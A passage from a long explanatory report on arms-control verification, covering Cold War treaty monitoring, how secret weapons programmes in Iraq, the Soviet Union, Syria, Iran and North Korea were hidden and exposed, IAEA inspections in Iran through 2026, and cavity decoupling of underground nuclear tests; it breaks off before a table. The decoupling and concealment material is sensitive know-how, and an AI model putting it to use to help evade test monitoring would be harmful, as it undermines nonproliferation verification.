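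The final text of SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry, except when this impeded verification of the treaty. One American officer who came to oppose the treaty called this a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He said the Soviets promised not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered, but then kept those provisions from covering what the Americans wanted.

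Another drawback of the rule was that to prove encryption had blocked a check, American officials would have had to reveal which radio channels they listened to and what they could no longer work out. For this reason, Graybeal expected telemetry to be one of the most sensitive subjects under SALT II. He regarded Soviet uncertainty about American capabilities as one of the best deterrents to cheating, and every detailed complaint would reduce that uncertainty.

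The United States never ratified SALT II, although both governments said they would respect its limits. President Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986. He cited Soviet violations that included encrypted telemetry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite detected the best-known Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty, a ten-storey radar under construction in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. Work had begun several years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. A structure of that size is hard to hide, so the delay in finding it may have had more to do with where the satellites were looking than with concealment. Analysts still found it well before 1987, when they expected it to start working.

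The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. An inland radar could help direct interceptor missiles to defend the whole country, which the treaty was meant to prevent. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood almost 3,000 miles from the north-east border (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*) and faced across Soviet territory.

Soviet officials said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Outsiders could test this cover story because the direction an antenna faces limits its uses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that its orientation was poor for tracking satellites and ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a photograph of the site from a Swedish company that sold satellite images,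 according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The photograph let people without access to American intelligence see the radar.

Some Soviet officials already agreed with the Americans. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Soviet side had given the Americans numerous explanations about space, which the Americans disputed. George Washington University holds a translation of the note.

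The government took almost three more years to say this in public. In 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). It also handed the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington rejected the compromises and demanded complete destruction (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). By then the leadership had decided to take it down. Shevardnadze said this gave Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

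The satellites had revealed the radar's location and orientation early on. Most of the six years between detection and admission were spent disputing its purpose and finding terms on which the Soviet government would give it up.

### How the MX plan separated number from location

A state may have a good reason to hide its weapons even while complying with a treaty. If an enemy knows exactly where every missile is, it can try to destroy them all in a first strike. When American planners were deciding how to base the MX, a large new ten-warhead missile, they wanted to keep each missile's position secret and still let the Soviet Union count the missiles.

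Under the plan that Carter approved in September 1979, the US Air Force would have built 200 missiles and housed them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. Crews would have moved each missile around its own group of shelters and put convincing dummies in the rest. A Soviet planner who wanted to be sure of destroying all 200 missiles would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters.

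To make the missiles countable, workers would assemble each one with its launcher in the open, slowly enough for satellites to record it. They would then move it along a special route into its group of shelters and block the way in behind it, so that a second missile could not easily follow. Crews could open removable panels in the shelter roofs to show passing satellites that the group held only one missile, then close them and shuffle the missile among the shelters again.

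If the United States had hidden an extra missile in 20 of the 200 groups, and the Soviets had opened 20 groups at random, the chance of missing every extra missile would have been 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181, or about 11%. The Soviets would have had an 89% chance of catching the violation. After the reshuffle, an attacker who picked one shelter in a group would still have had only a 1 in 23 chance of hitting the missile. A similar way of checking numbers without revealing locations might suit an agreement on AI computing, if states would declare how much equipment they had but not where all of it was.

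The plan depended on American cooperation. Soviet officials objected that thousands of identical shelters were themselves a form of deliberate concealment. President Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, after strong opposition in Nevada and Utah, so nobody found out whether the counting would have satisfied Soviet officials.

### Uncovering weapons on request

Later treaties relied much more on this kind of cooperation. START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment, so a verifier no longer had to prove a motive. It still let each side cover weapons at missile bases and use shelters against the weather. In return, each side had to uncover some of its weapons when the other asked.

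The most direct treaty rules against concealment covered missiles on trucks, which the CIA had doubted it could count. START I confined their garages to declared areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Up to seven times a year, one side could ask the other to display weapons in the open. For mobile missiles, crews had twelve hours to open the garage roofs in the chosen areas and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. They had to leave everything in view until eighteen hours after the request, long enough for satellites to pass over. The display could not show launchers that were out on the road, but it made those at each base much easier to count.

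START I also required each side, with a few exceptions, to broadcast its missile-test telemetry without encryption and give the other side recordings. Because recordings are of limited use without knowing how the data is arranged, the treaty required each side to explain the format too. According to the text held by the Federation of American Scientists, the testing side had 50 days after each flight to provide, among other things, the number of data words in a frame, the number of frames sent each second, and the location of each kind of information in the frame. American officials no longer had to reveal which channels they could intercept, since both sides were entitled to nearly all of them.

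Declaring missile locations changed what verifiers had to look for. The data attached to SALT II gave only totals, such as 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. An analyst had to count the whole force to show that it was too large, and hidden missiles could make an illegal force look legal. START I added a list of declared sites, so a single missile found somewhere else was evidence of a violation. Inspectors could visit the declared sites to check the list, while satellites watched the rest of the country. A state that wanted to cheat had to hide the weapon and also keep its paperwork, movements and bases consistent with a false declaration.

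### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty of this kind, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). It kept the bans on interference and concealment. It had no limit on throw-weight, so verification required less telemetry, and the two sides exchanged data on no more than five missile tests a year.

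Much of the monitoring stopped well before the treaty ended. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia halted the required data exchanges in 2023, after inspections had already ended. Both governments said they were still observing the limits. The most important loss for the United States was probably the warhead count. Inspectors had been able to check how many warheads a chosen missile carried, which no satellite can see.

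When New START expired in February 2026, its ban on concealment and the right to request new inspections ended. Satellites can observe as much of a Russian missile base as before, but if Russia or the United States now puts a roof over a silo or encrypts every missile test, the other can't call it a breach of the treaty.

By December 2026 nothing had replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. In August, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

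Russia and the United States still notify each other before certain missile launches and still run risk reduction centres that pass messages around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). These arrangements help prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they do not show how many weapons either country has. The same analysis suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily observe the old limit of 700.

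The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate, which may leave some room for talks. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis yet for early disarmament negotiations among the three, the Russian state outlet RT reported.

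## How were secret weapons programmes hidden, and what exposed them?

Cold War arms treaties covered weapons that both governments admitted having. A secret programme is harder to verify because the state denies that it exists and outsiders don't know which building to photograph. Five such programmes have become public in enough detail to compare: Iraq's uranium enrichment before 1991, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and North Korea's enrichment plants.

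Four of the five programmes were nuclear. A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment for a weapon raises that share to about 90%. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, sends inspectors to check that these countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

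### Iraq's calutrons

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the next year Iraqi physicists began working in secret on uranium enrichment, mainly with machines called calutrons. A calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 a little more sharply than that of uranium-238, so collectors can catch the two isotopes separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but later dropped them because they were slow and wasted electricity, and declassified much of the design.

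Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams that uncovered Iraq's programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole effort cost perhaps $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. For nine years neither the IAEA nor, apparently, any intelligence agency recognised what Iraq was doing. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited two reactors. They had no routine right to inspect the other buildings, because they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it a reason to.

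The production plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. Its main building had space for 70 calutrons and drew on 132 transformers of one megawatt each. A power supply of that size might have given the plant away, but the line from the nearest big substation ran underground for several kilometres. The site had no air defences or rows of fences, because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraqi buyers ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which attracted little attention, and finished them at home. In full operation, the plant would have given off a lot of heat, which infrared sensors might have picked up, but only eight calutrons were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

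American analysts noticed Tarmiya, but they thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Early in the war, a US aircraft that had been diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded from this reaction that the building was important, and they destroyed it and an identical complex in the north, still without knowing what it was for.

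An engineer who fled Iraq in May 1991, while the first UN inspection team was in the country, described a huge calutron project. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, he revealed parts of it that had almost entirely escaped detection. Analysts had discounted calutrons because the United States had found them inefficient. An earlier hint came in 1989, when US Customs seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq that were probably meant for calutrons. The physicist Andre Gsponer claims in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* to have worked out in 1979 that Iraq had chosen calutrons, but he wrote the paper after inspectors had confirmed the programme.

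Satellite images became much more useful once analysts knew what they were looking for. In May and June 1991 observers saw Iraqi crews repeatedly bury, dig up and move large round objects. Inspectors chased these for a week, reaching one army base on 23 June, but guards kept them out for three days and then showed them an empty compound. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that photo interpreters next picked out a site near Fallujah. The inspectors arrived there without warning on 28 June and watched from a water tower as about 100 trucks left by the back. Team members drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the calutron magnets while Iraqi security men shot at the team. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes soon afterwards.

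By Iraq's account, Tarmiya had produced only about 600 grams of uranium enriched to 4%. At full capacity it could have made enough for one or two bombs a year. Inspectors also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a weapon from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, attributes these discoveries to the unusual inspection rights that the UN Security Council had imposed on Iraq after its defeat.

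### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the work the convention banned. Much of it took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. This was a good cover because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect them. In 1975 *The Boston Globe* reported that US satellites had photographed suspected germ-weapon plants, but photographs of the outside could not prove what the plants made.

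In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and the argument lasted more than a decade. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, took a team to the city in 1992 to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

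The outbreak pointed to one laboratory but revealed little about the rest of the programme. Western governments learned its scale when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. By then the programme had been running behind its civilian front for about sixteen years. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

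Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor with North Korean help in a desert valley near the Euphrates. The design resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, which Western analysts knew well from satellite pictures, so the builders enclosed the reactor with plain outer walls and a flat roof. They also laid the cooling-water pipes underground and left out the fences and air defences that usually surround such a site.

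In April 2008, US intelligence officials described how they had discovered Syria's reactor. Reports of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea had led them to search satellite images of the region, where they found a large building they could not explain. In spring 2007 they obtained photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside the reactor during its construction. According to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a senior Syrian nuclear official's computer.

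Israel bombed a building in Syria on 6 September 2007. Satellites then recorded Syrian crews clearing the wreckage and putting up a new building in the same place. IAEA inspectors got one visit, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that Syria's declared material did not explain. Three years later the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

### Natanz and Fordow

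Iran chose centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. A centrifuge plant uses far less electricity than one that uses calutrons and can fit in an ordinary building or a tunnel, so it is harder to detect by satellite.

In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. Work there had begun about two years earlier. The exiles thought it was a factory for reactor fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, found the site in commercial satellite images and recognised it as a centrifuge plant. This was easier because Iran had not yet covered the two large underground halls. American officials later said they had already known about Natanz, so the exiles may have provided only the first public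 lead.

Fordow is a smaller plant, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they had known about it for some time. Iran had probably found out that they knew. The three governments have not published what first led them to the site. Iran dated the project to 2007, but commercial satellite images held by the IAEA showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. An analyst who learns of a site can check old images to see when digging started.

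### North Korea's centrifuges

North Korea's purchases exposed its uranium enrichment programme. By 2002 US intelligence had evidence that it was buying large quantities of centrifuge materials. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who sold the technology to several countries, had supplied North Korea with sample centrifuges. In 2003 European authorities stopped a shipment of German aluminium tubes suited to centrifuge casings. American laboratories later found traces of highly enriched uranium on papers that North Korea had handed over to document its plutonium work, but neither the traces nor the purchases showed where the centrifuges were.

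The North Koreans themselves revealed the location of their enrichment plant. In November 2010 they took the American physicist Siegfried Hecker into a building at Yongbyon, their main nuclear centre, and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had regularly photographed the building, and foreign inspectors had known it as a fuel workshop. Outside analysts have since argued over a suspected second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2026) found in images from April that North Korea had finished another building at Yongbyon, widely believed to be a new enrichment plant. Analysts watched its construction, but they still have to infer its purpose from the outside.

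### Where the first leads came from

| Site or programme | Main concealment | Time hidden | First known lead | What satellites contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | Ordinary industrial buildings, buried power line | About 9 years, to 1991 | Defector | Showed Tarmiya but not its purpose; later located the moved magnets |
| Soviet biological weapons | Civilian drug business | About 16 years, to 1989 | Suspect buildings, then an outbreak; a defector revealed the scale | Raised early suspicion |
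| Syria, al-Kibar | Plain shell around the reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Reports of North Korean contacts, then photographs from the ground | Located a building that analysts could not explain |
| Iran, Natanz | Underground halls | About 2 years, to 2002 | Exile group, at least in public | Helped identify it as a centrifuge plant |
| Iran, Fordow | Mountain tunnels | At least 3 years, to 2009 | Not public | Dated the construction |
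| North Korea, Yongbyon centrifuges | Machines inside a known building | Programme suspected by 2002, plant seen in 2010 | Procurement | Showed the building but not the centrifuges |

In four of the six cases in the table, the first known lead came from people or purchases. The Soviet case is mixed, and nobody outside government knows what the first lead to Fordow was. Imagery alone did not establish the purpose of any of these sites, but it revealed the building at al-Kibar, and inspectors would probably not have caught the Iraqi convoy without it.

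The comparison somewhat understates the value of satellites, because programmes that overhead images expose early are not remembered as secrets. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, isn't in the table because a satellite found it during construction. Intelligence agencies also protect their sources, so the first publicly known lead may not have been the first they had. Human sources can also mislead, as the false belief in Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003 showed.

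The table also can't yield a detection rate, because it leaves out every programme that nobody has found. It would look the same whether states ran six secret projects of this sort and verifiers caught them all, or ran sixty and verifiers caught a tenth. The durations probably also understate how long such a secret can last, because the table omits any project that has stayed hidden for longer.

### What the IAEA changed after Iraq

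Iraq had hidden its calutrons at a site that inspectors visited, so the IAEA's member states agreed that the Agency had to look for undeclared activity as well as count declared material. In 1992 its board confirmed that the Agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places and use information from governments. Before the Iraq case, according to Davis and Kay, the Agency's directors had refused to work with intelligence agencies. The Agency tried the new approach in February 1993, after American officials showed the board satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. It demanded to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused.

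*Environmental sampling* let inspectors detect work that had already stopped. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles of uranium dust, some only a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment plants shed such particles, and cleaning rarely removes all of them. A particle that contains 60% uranium-235 must have been enriched, because natural uranium never contains that much.

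In 2003 inspectors took samples at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. Iran had delayed the sampling and renovated the building, but the inspectors' swipe cloths still picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, and later comparison with samples from Pakistan largely supported this. The sampling exposed the secret work, but it could easily have led the Agency to accuse Iran of making highly enriched uranium, which it had not yet done.

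The biggest legal change was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the board approved in 1997 and each country can choose to adopt. States that adopt it have to report much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and certain exports. To resolve doubts, inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants and take samples there, usually with 24 hours' notice. They need to give only two hours' notice to see another building on a site they are already inspecting. Under the protocol, inspectors visiting the reactors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the rest of the site, and Iraq would have had little time to move things.

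The Agency also began to buy commercial satellite images, which inspectors use to prepare for visits and to compare a state's declarations with what is on the ground.

The protocol works only while a state applies it. Iran, which never ratified it, applied it from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021 under the agreement that limited its nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its board dated 4 June, notes that without the protocol the Agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

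### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iran's declared plants almost every day. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an inspection on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the inspection never took place. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on practical steps for inspections, which lasted until November.

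By late February 2026, inspectors had returned at least once to every plant that had not been bombed, except for a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). They had not returned to any of the bombed plants. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. The IAEA returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station in early June. In the following period, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In the last quarter before the board's November meeting, Bushehr was again the only place inspectors visited, Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

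The Agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images of the bombed sites. In early 2026 it saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, and regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It told its board that without access it could not confirm what the activity was for.

Iran has covered much of what the satellites could see. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) found in late January that trucks were bringing soil to bury two of the three tunnel entrances at Isfahan. By 8 February Iran had blocked all three, according to *Satellite images show all entrances to Iran's Isfahan nuclear site* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Iran also put a new roof over the frame of a bombed building at Isfahan where centrifuge parts may have been made. *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying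 strategic sites amid US tensions* (Ynetnews, 2026) describes successive images of a new building at the Parchin military complex, which got a metal roof, then a partial cover, and then disappeared under what experts took to be concrete.

Iran's motive is hard to tell from above. Soil in a tunnel entrance weakens a blast and slows down commandos, and Iran had made similar preparations just before the American strikes of June 2025. Albright and colleagues thought the Isfahan roof might hide the recovery of equipment, or might mean only that Iran considered the building worth repairing. Both could be true. JNS's *Iran* reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in late November that Iran had built underground to protect its sites, not to conceal them. That is at least partly believable after two bombing campaigns, but the covers block the view whatever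 their purpose.

Digging is easier to detect. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) studied six years of images of Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex near Natanz where Western intelligence agencies suspect that Iran is building an undeclared enrichment plant. The images showed more road activity in 2026 than in the earlier years studied, along with newly hardened entrances and the removal of excavated rock. Israeli intelligence had reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain, but the images could neither support nor refute this, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

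In November analysts publicised another tunnel site, between Isfahan and Natanz. Lair (2026), in *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, counted five planned entrances and saw from the heaps of excavated rock that the plan had changed. The diggers had started on the western side of the mountain, brought out red spoil and given up after a few months, perhaps because the rock there was poor. Lair thinks the site is a missile base because it looks like others in Iran, but wants to see permanent buildings before being more confident. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that visible work began in December 2025. The site therefore took almost a year to become widely known, even though Iran is one of the most closely watched countries in the world. Governments may well have spotted it sooner.

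The uranium is the most serious gap. When the bombing began, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), citing IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, reported that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for almost eighteen months. Grossi said in June that most people assumed it was still at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check. Iraq offers a discouraging precedent. At the height of the 1991 bombing, it moved irradiated highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. According to IAEA (1992), inspectors found the fuel readily because the Iraqis showed them where it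 was.

The Agency does not know the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or whether enrichment has stopped. It can't confirm that Iran has suspended reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. It also doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. That problem began before the war, when inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make them. The Agency still does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that Iran declared in June 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

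None of this is evidence that Iran is building a bomb. The Agency said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran had diverted it. Grossi asked Iran for gradual steps towards inspections. Iran answered that normal monitoring was impossible while the United States was threatening to attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the State Department is also trying to recruit human sources, offering $20 million and possible relocation to people with information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer appalling and suggested that it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

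## Can an underground nuclear test be hidden?

The United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity and measured how much the cavity weakened the seismic waves. The results suggest that a state might use this method to hide a test with the energy of a few hundred tonnes of TNT. Specialists generally agree that it is impractical above 10,000 tonnes, which is less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

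The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network, with 307 of the planned 337 facilities operating (CTBTO, 2026).

### How seismologists find an explosion

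At each seismic station, a computer compares the ground motion of the last few seconds with the average over a longer period, and registers a signal when the ratio between them exceeds a set level. Many stations are arrays of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Adding their recordings together strengthens a real signal relative to the noise, in theory by the square root of the number of instruments, so sixteen seismometers give a fourfold gain. Software then looks for a single place and time of origin that would explain the signals at several stations, usually at least three.

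Next, analysts must work out what caused the event. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US National Research Council study, counted more than 600 catalogued earthquakes a day, besides mine blasts. Analysts can rule out many of these earthquakes by depth, since nobody is likely to set off a bomb 10 km down. For the rest, they compare types of wave. Explosions mainly produce compression waves, called P-waves, while earthquakes produce stronger S-waves, which shake the ground from side to side.

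The older method of comparing P-waves with surface waves fails for small events because the surface waves are too weak to detect above the noise. Analysts instead compare high-frequency P-waves and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 km. In some areas, these regional signals can reveal explosions as small as a few tonnes. But the Earth's crust distorts the signals, so seismologists must first calibrate each region with events they already understand.

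The size of an event is given by its body-wave magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>, which is based on the logarithm of the P-wave's amplitude. One unit of magnitude means a tenfold difference in amplitude. For tests in hard rock where waves travel efficiently, as they do around China's Lop Nur test site, the National Academies study gives this relation:

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y

An explosion's seismic magnitude is about 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. A 1-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of 4.45, and a 10-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.2. In Nevada, where the ground weakens the waves more, 4.05 replaces 4.45. Below magnitude 4, the study uses 1.0 instead of 0.75. The 0.75 partly reflects the practice of burying bigger bombs deeper, which would not apply to very small tests.

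### The 1963 dispute over inspections

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not tell from a distance whether many small seismic events were earthquakes or explosions. To find out, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for radioactivity or signs of drilling. When President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, they could not agree on how many visits each side could make a year.

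In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspection visits and a few automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. He thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated this would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten visits. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, but Khrushchev would not go above three. That August the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal.

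The United States had once wanted about twenty inspections a year. It narrowed its gap with the Soviet Union by reducing that number, partly because its seismologists had become better at monitoring Soviet territory from outside. But better monitoring did not address Soviet leaders' objection that foreign inspectors would be spies.

A network that can detect smaller explosions also picks up many more small earthquakes that somebody has to explain. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit that the threshold falls. In 1959 American scientists proposed a way to make a large explosion look like a small one, which gave opponents of a ban a reason to distrust any threshold.

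### How a cavity weakens the signal

The method is called *decoupling*. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits close to the rock. The explosion melts and crushes the nearby rock and permanently pushes back the rock farther out, which sends strong waves through the ground.

In a large cavity, air separates the bomb from the walls. Most of the energy goes into heating this air, whose pressure may rise to about 100 times that of the atmosphere. The hot gas pushes on the walls over a wide area. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Engineers call such an explosion fully decoupled. Making the cavity larger would not weaken the waves further.

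The cavity also has to be deep. A common rule for keeping the gas in is that its pressure should not exceed half the pressure from the weight of the rock above:

p ≤ ½ρgh

Here ρ is the density of the rock, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the depth. At a depth of 1 km in salt with a density of 2,200 kg per cubic metre, the limit is about 106 atmospheres.

*Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, an early theoretical paper, predicted that a 1.7-kiloton explosion in a large salt cavity would produce seismic waves about 300 times smaller than those from an actual test in volcanic rock. To test this, American scientists set off chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine, in a project called Cowboy. They compared shots in spherical cavities of 6 or 15 feet radius (1.8 or 4.6 metres) with shots packed tightly into the salt. *Seismic Decoupling for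 Explosions in Spherical Cavities* reports that decoupling worked, but the charges were no bigger than a few tons.

### Salmon, Sterling and a Soviet test

The best evidence from nuclear explosions comes from two tests in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb, about 830 metres deep in the salt. The explosion left a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. On 3 December 1966 the United States set off a second bomb, the 0.38-kiloton Sterling, inside that cavity.

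The scientists compared Sterling's waves with Salmon's and with those from about two tons of ordinary explosive they fired in a nearby drill hole, according to *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi*. Sterling's waves were about 72 times weaker, give or take about 8, than those expected from an equal explosion packed into the salt. From a distance, the 380-tonne explosion produced waves like those from a packed explosion of a little over 5 tonnes. A calculation made just before the test had predicted a reduction of about 125 times.

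The Soviet Union tried a bigger test at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. A 64-kiloton explosion in 1971 had left a cavity about 74 metres across in a salt dome. In March 1976 Soviet scientists set off a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons inside it. The bomb was too powerful for the cavity to decouple the explosion fully. The seismic waves were only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal, although later computer models, adjusted to fit Sterling, gave a factor of 50 to 65.

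The National Academies study reports that the 1976 cavity test had a magnitude of 4.06 and that many seismic stations in Europe and Asia, and even in Canada, recorded it. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) states instead that the cavity hid the test from stations outside the Soviet Union. The National Academies account is more convincing because it includes these measurements and because news reports at the time identified the event as a decoupled test.

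### Could the network detect a decoupled kiloton?

A 1-kiloton test without a cavity would have a magnitude of 4.45. If a state could repeat Sterling's result with a bomb of that size, the waves would be 70 times weaker. This would lower the magnitude by log<sub>10</sub> 70, or 1.85, to 2.60, the same as that of an ordinary 14-tonne explosion.

The international network would very probably miss it. According to the National Academies study, in 2007 the network's main stations had a 90% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.4 event in Asia, Europe or North Africa, but only about a 10% chance at magnitude 3.0. Other seismic networks close to the site would do better, with a 90% chance at magnitude 2.8 and 10% at 2.2.

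The study converted these thresholds into the largest yields a state could test at each level of risk. The figures are in tonnes and assume ground that carries waves well:

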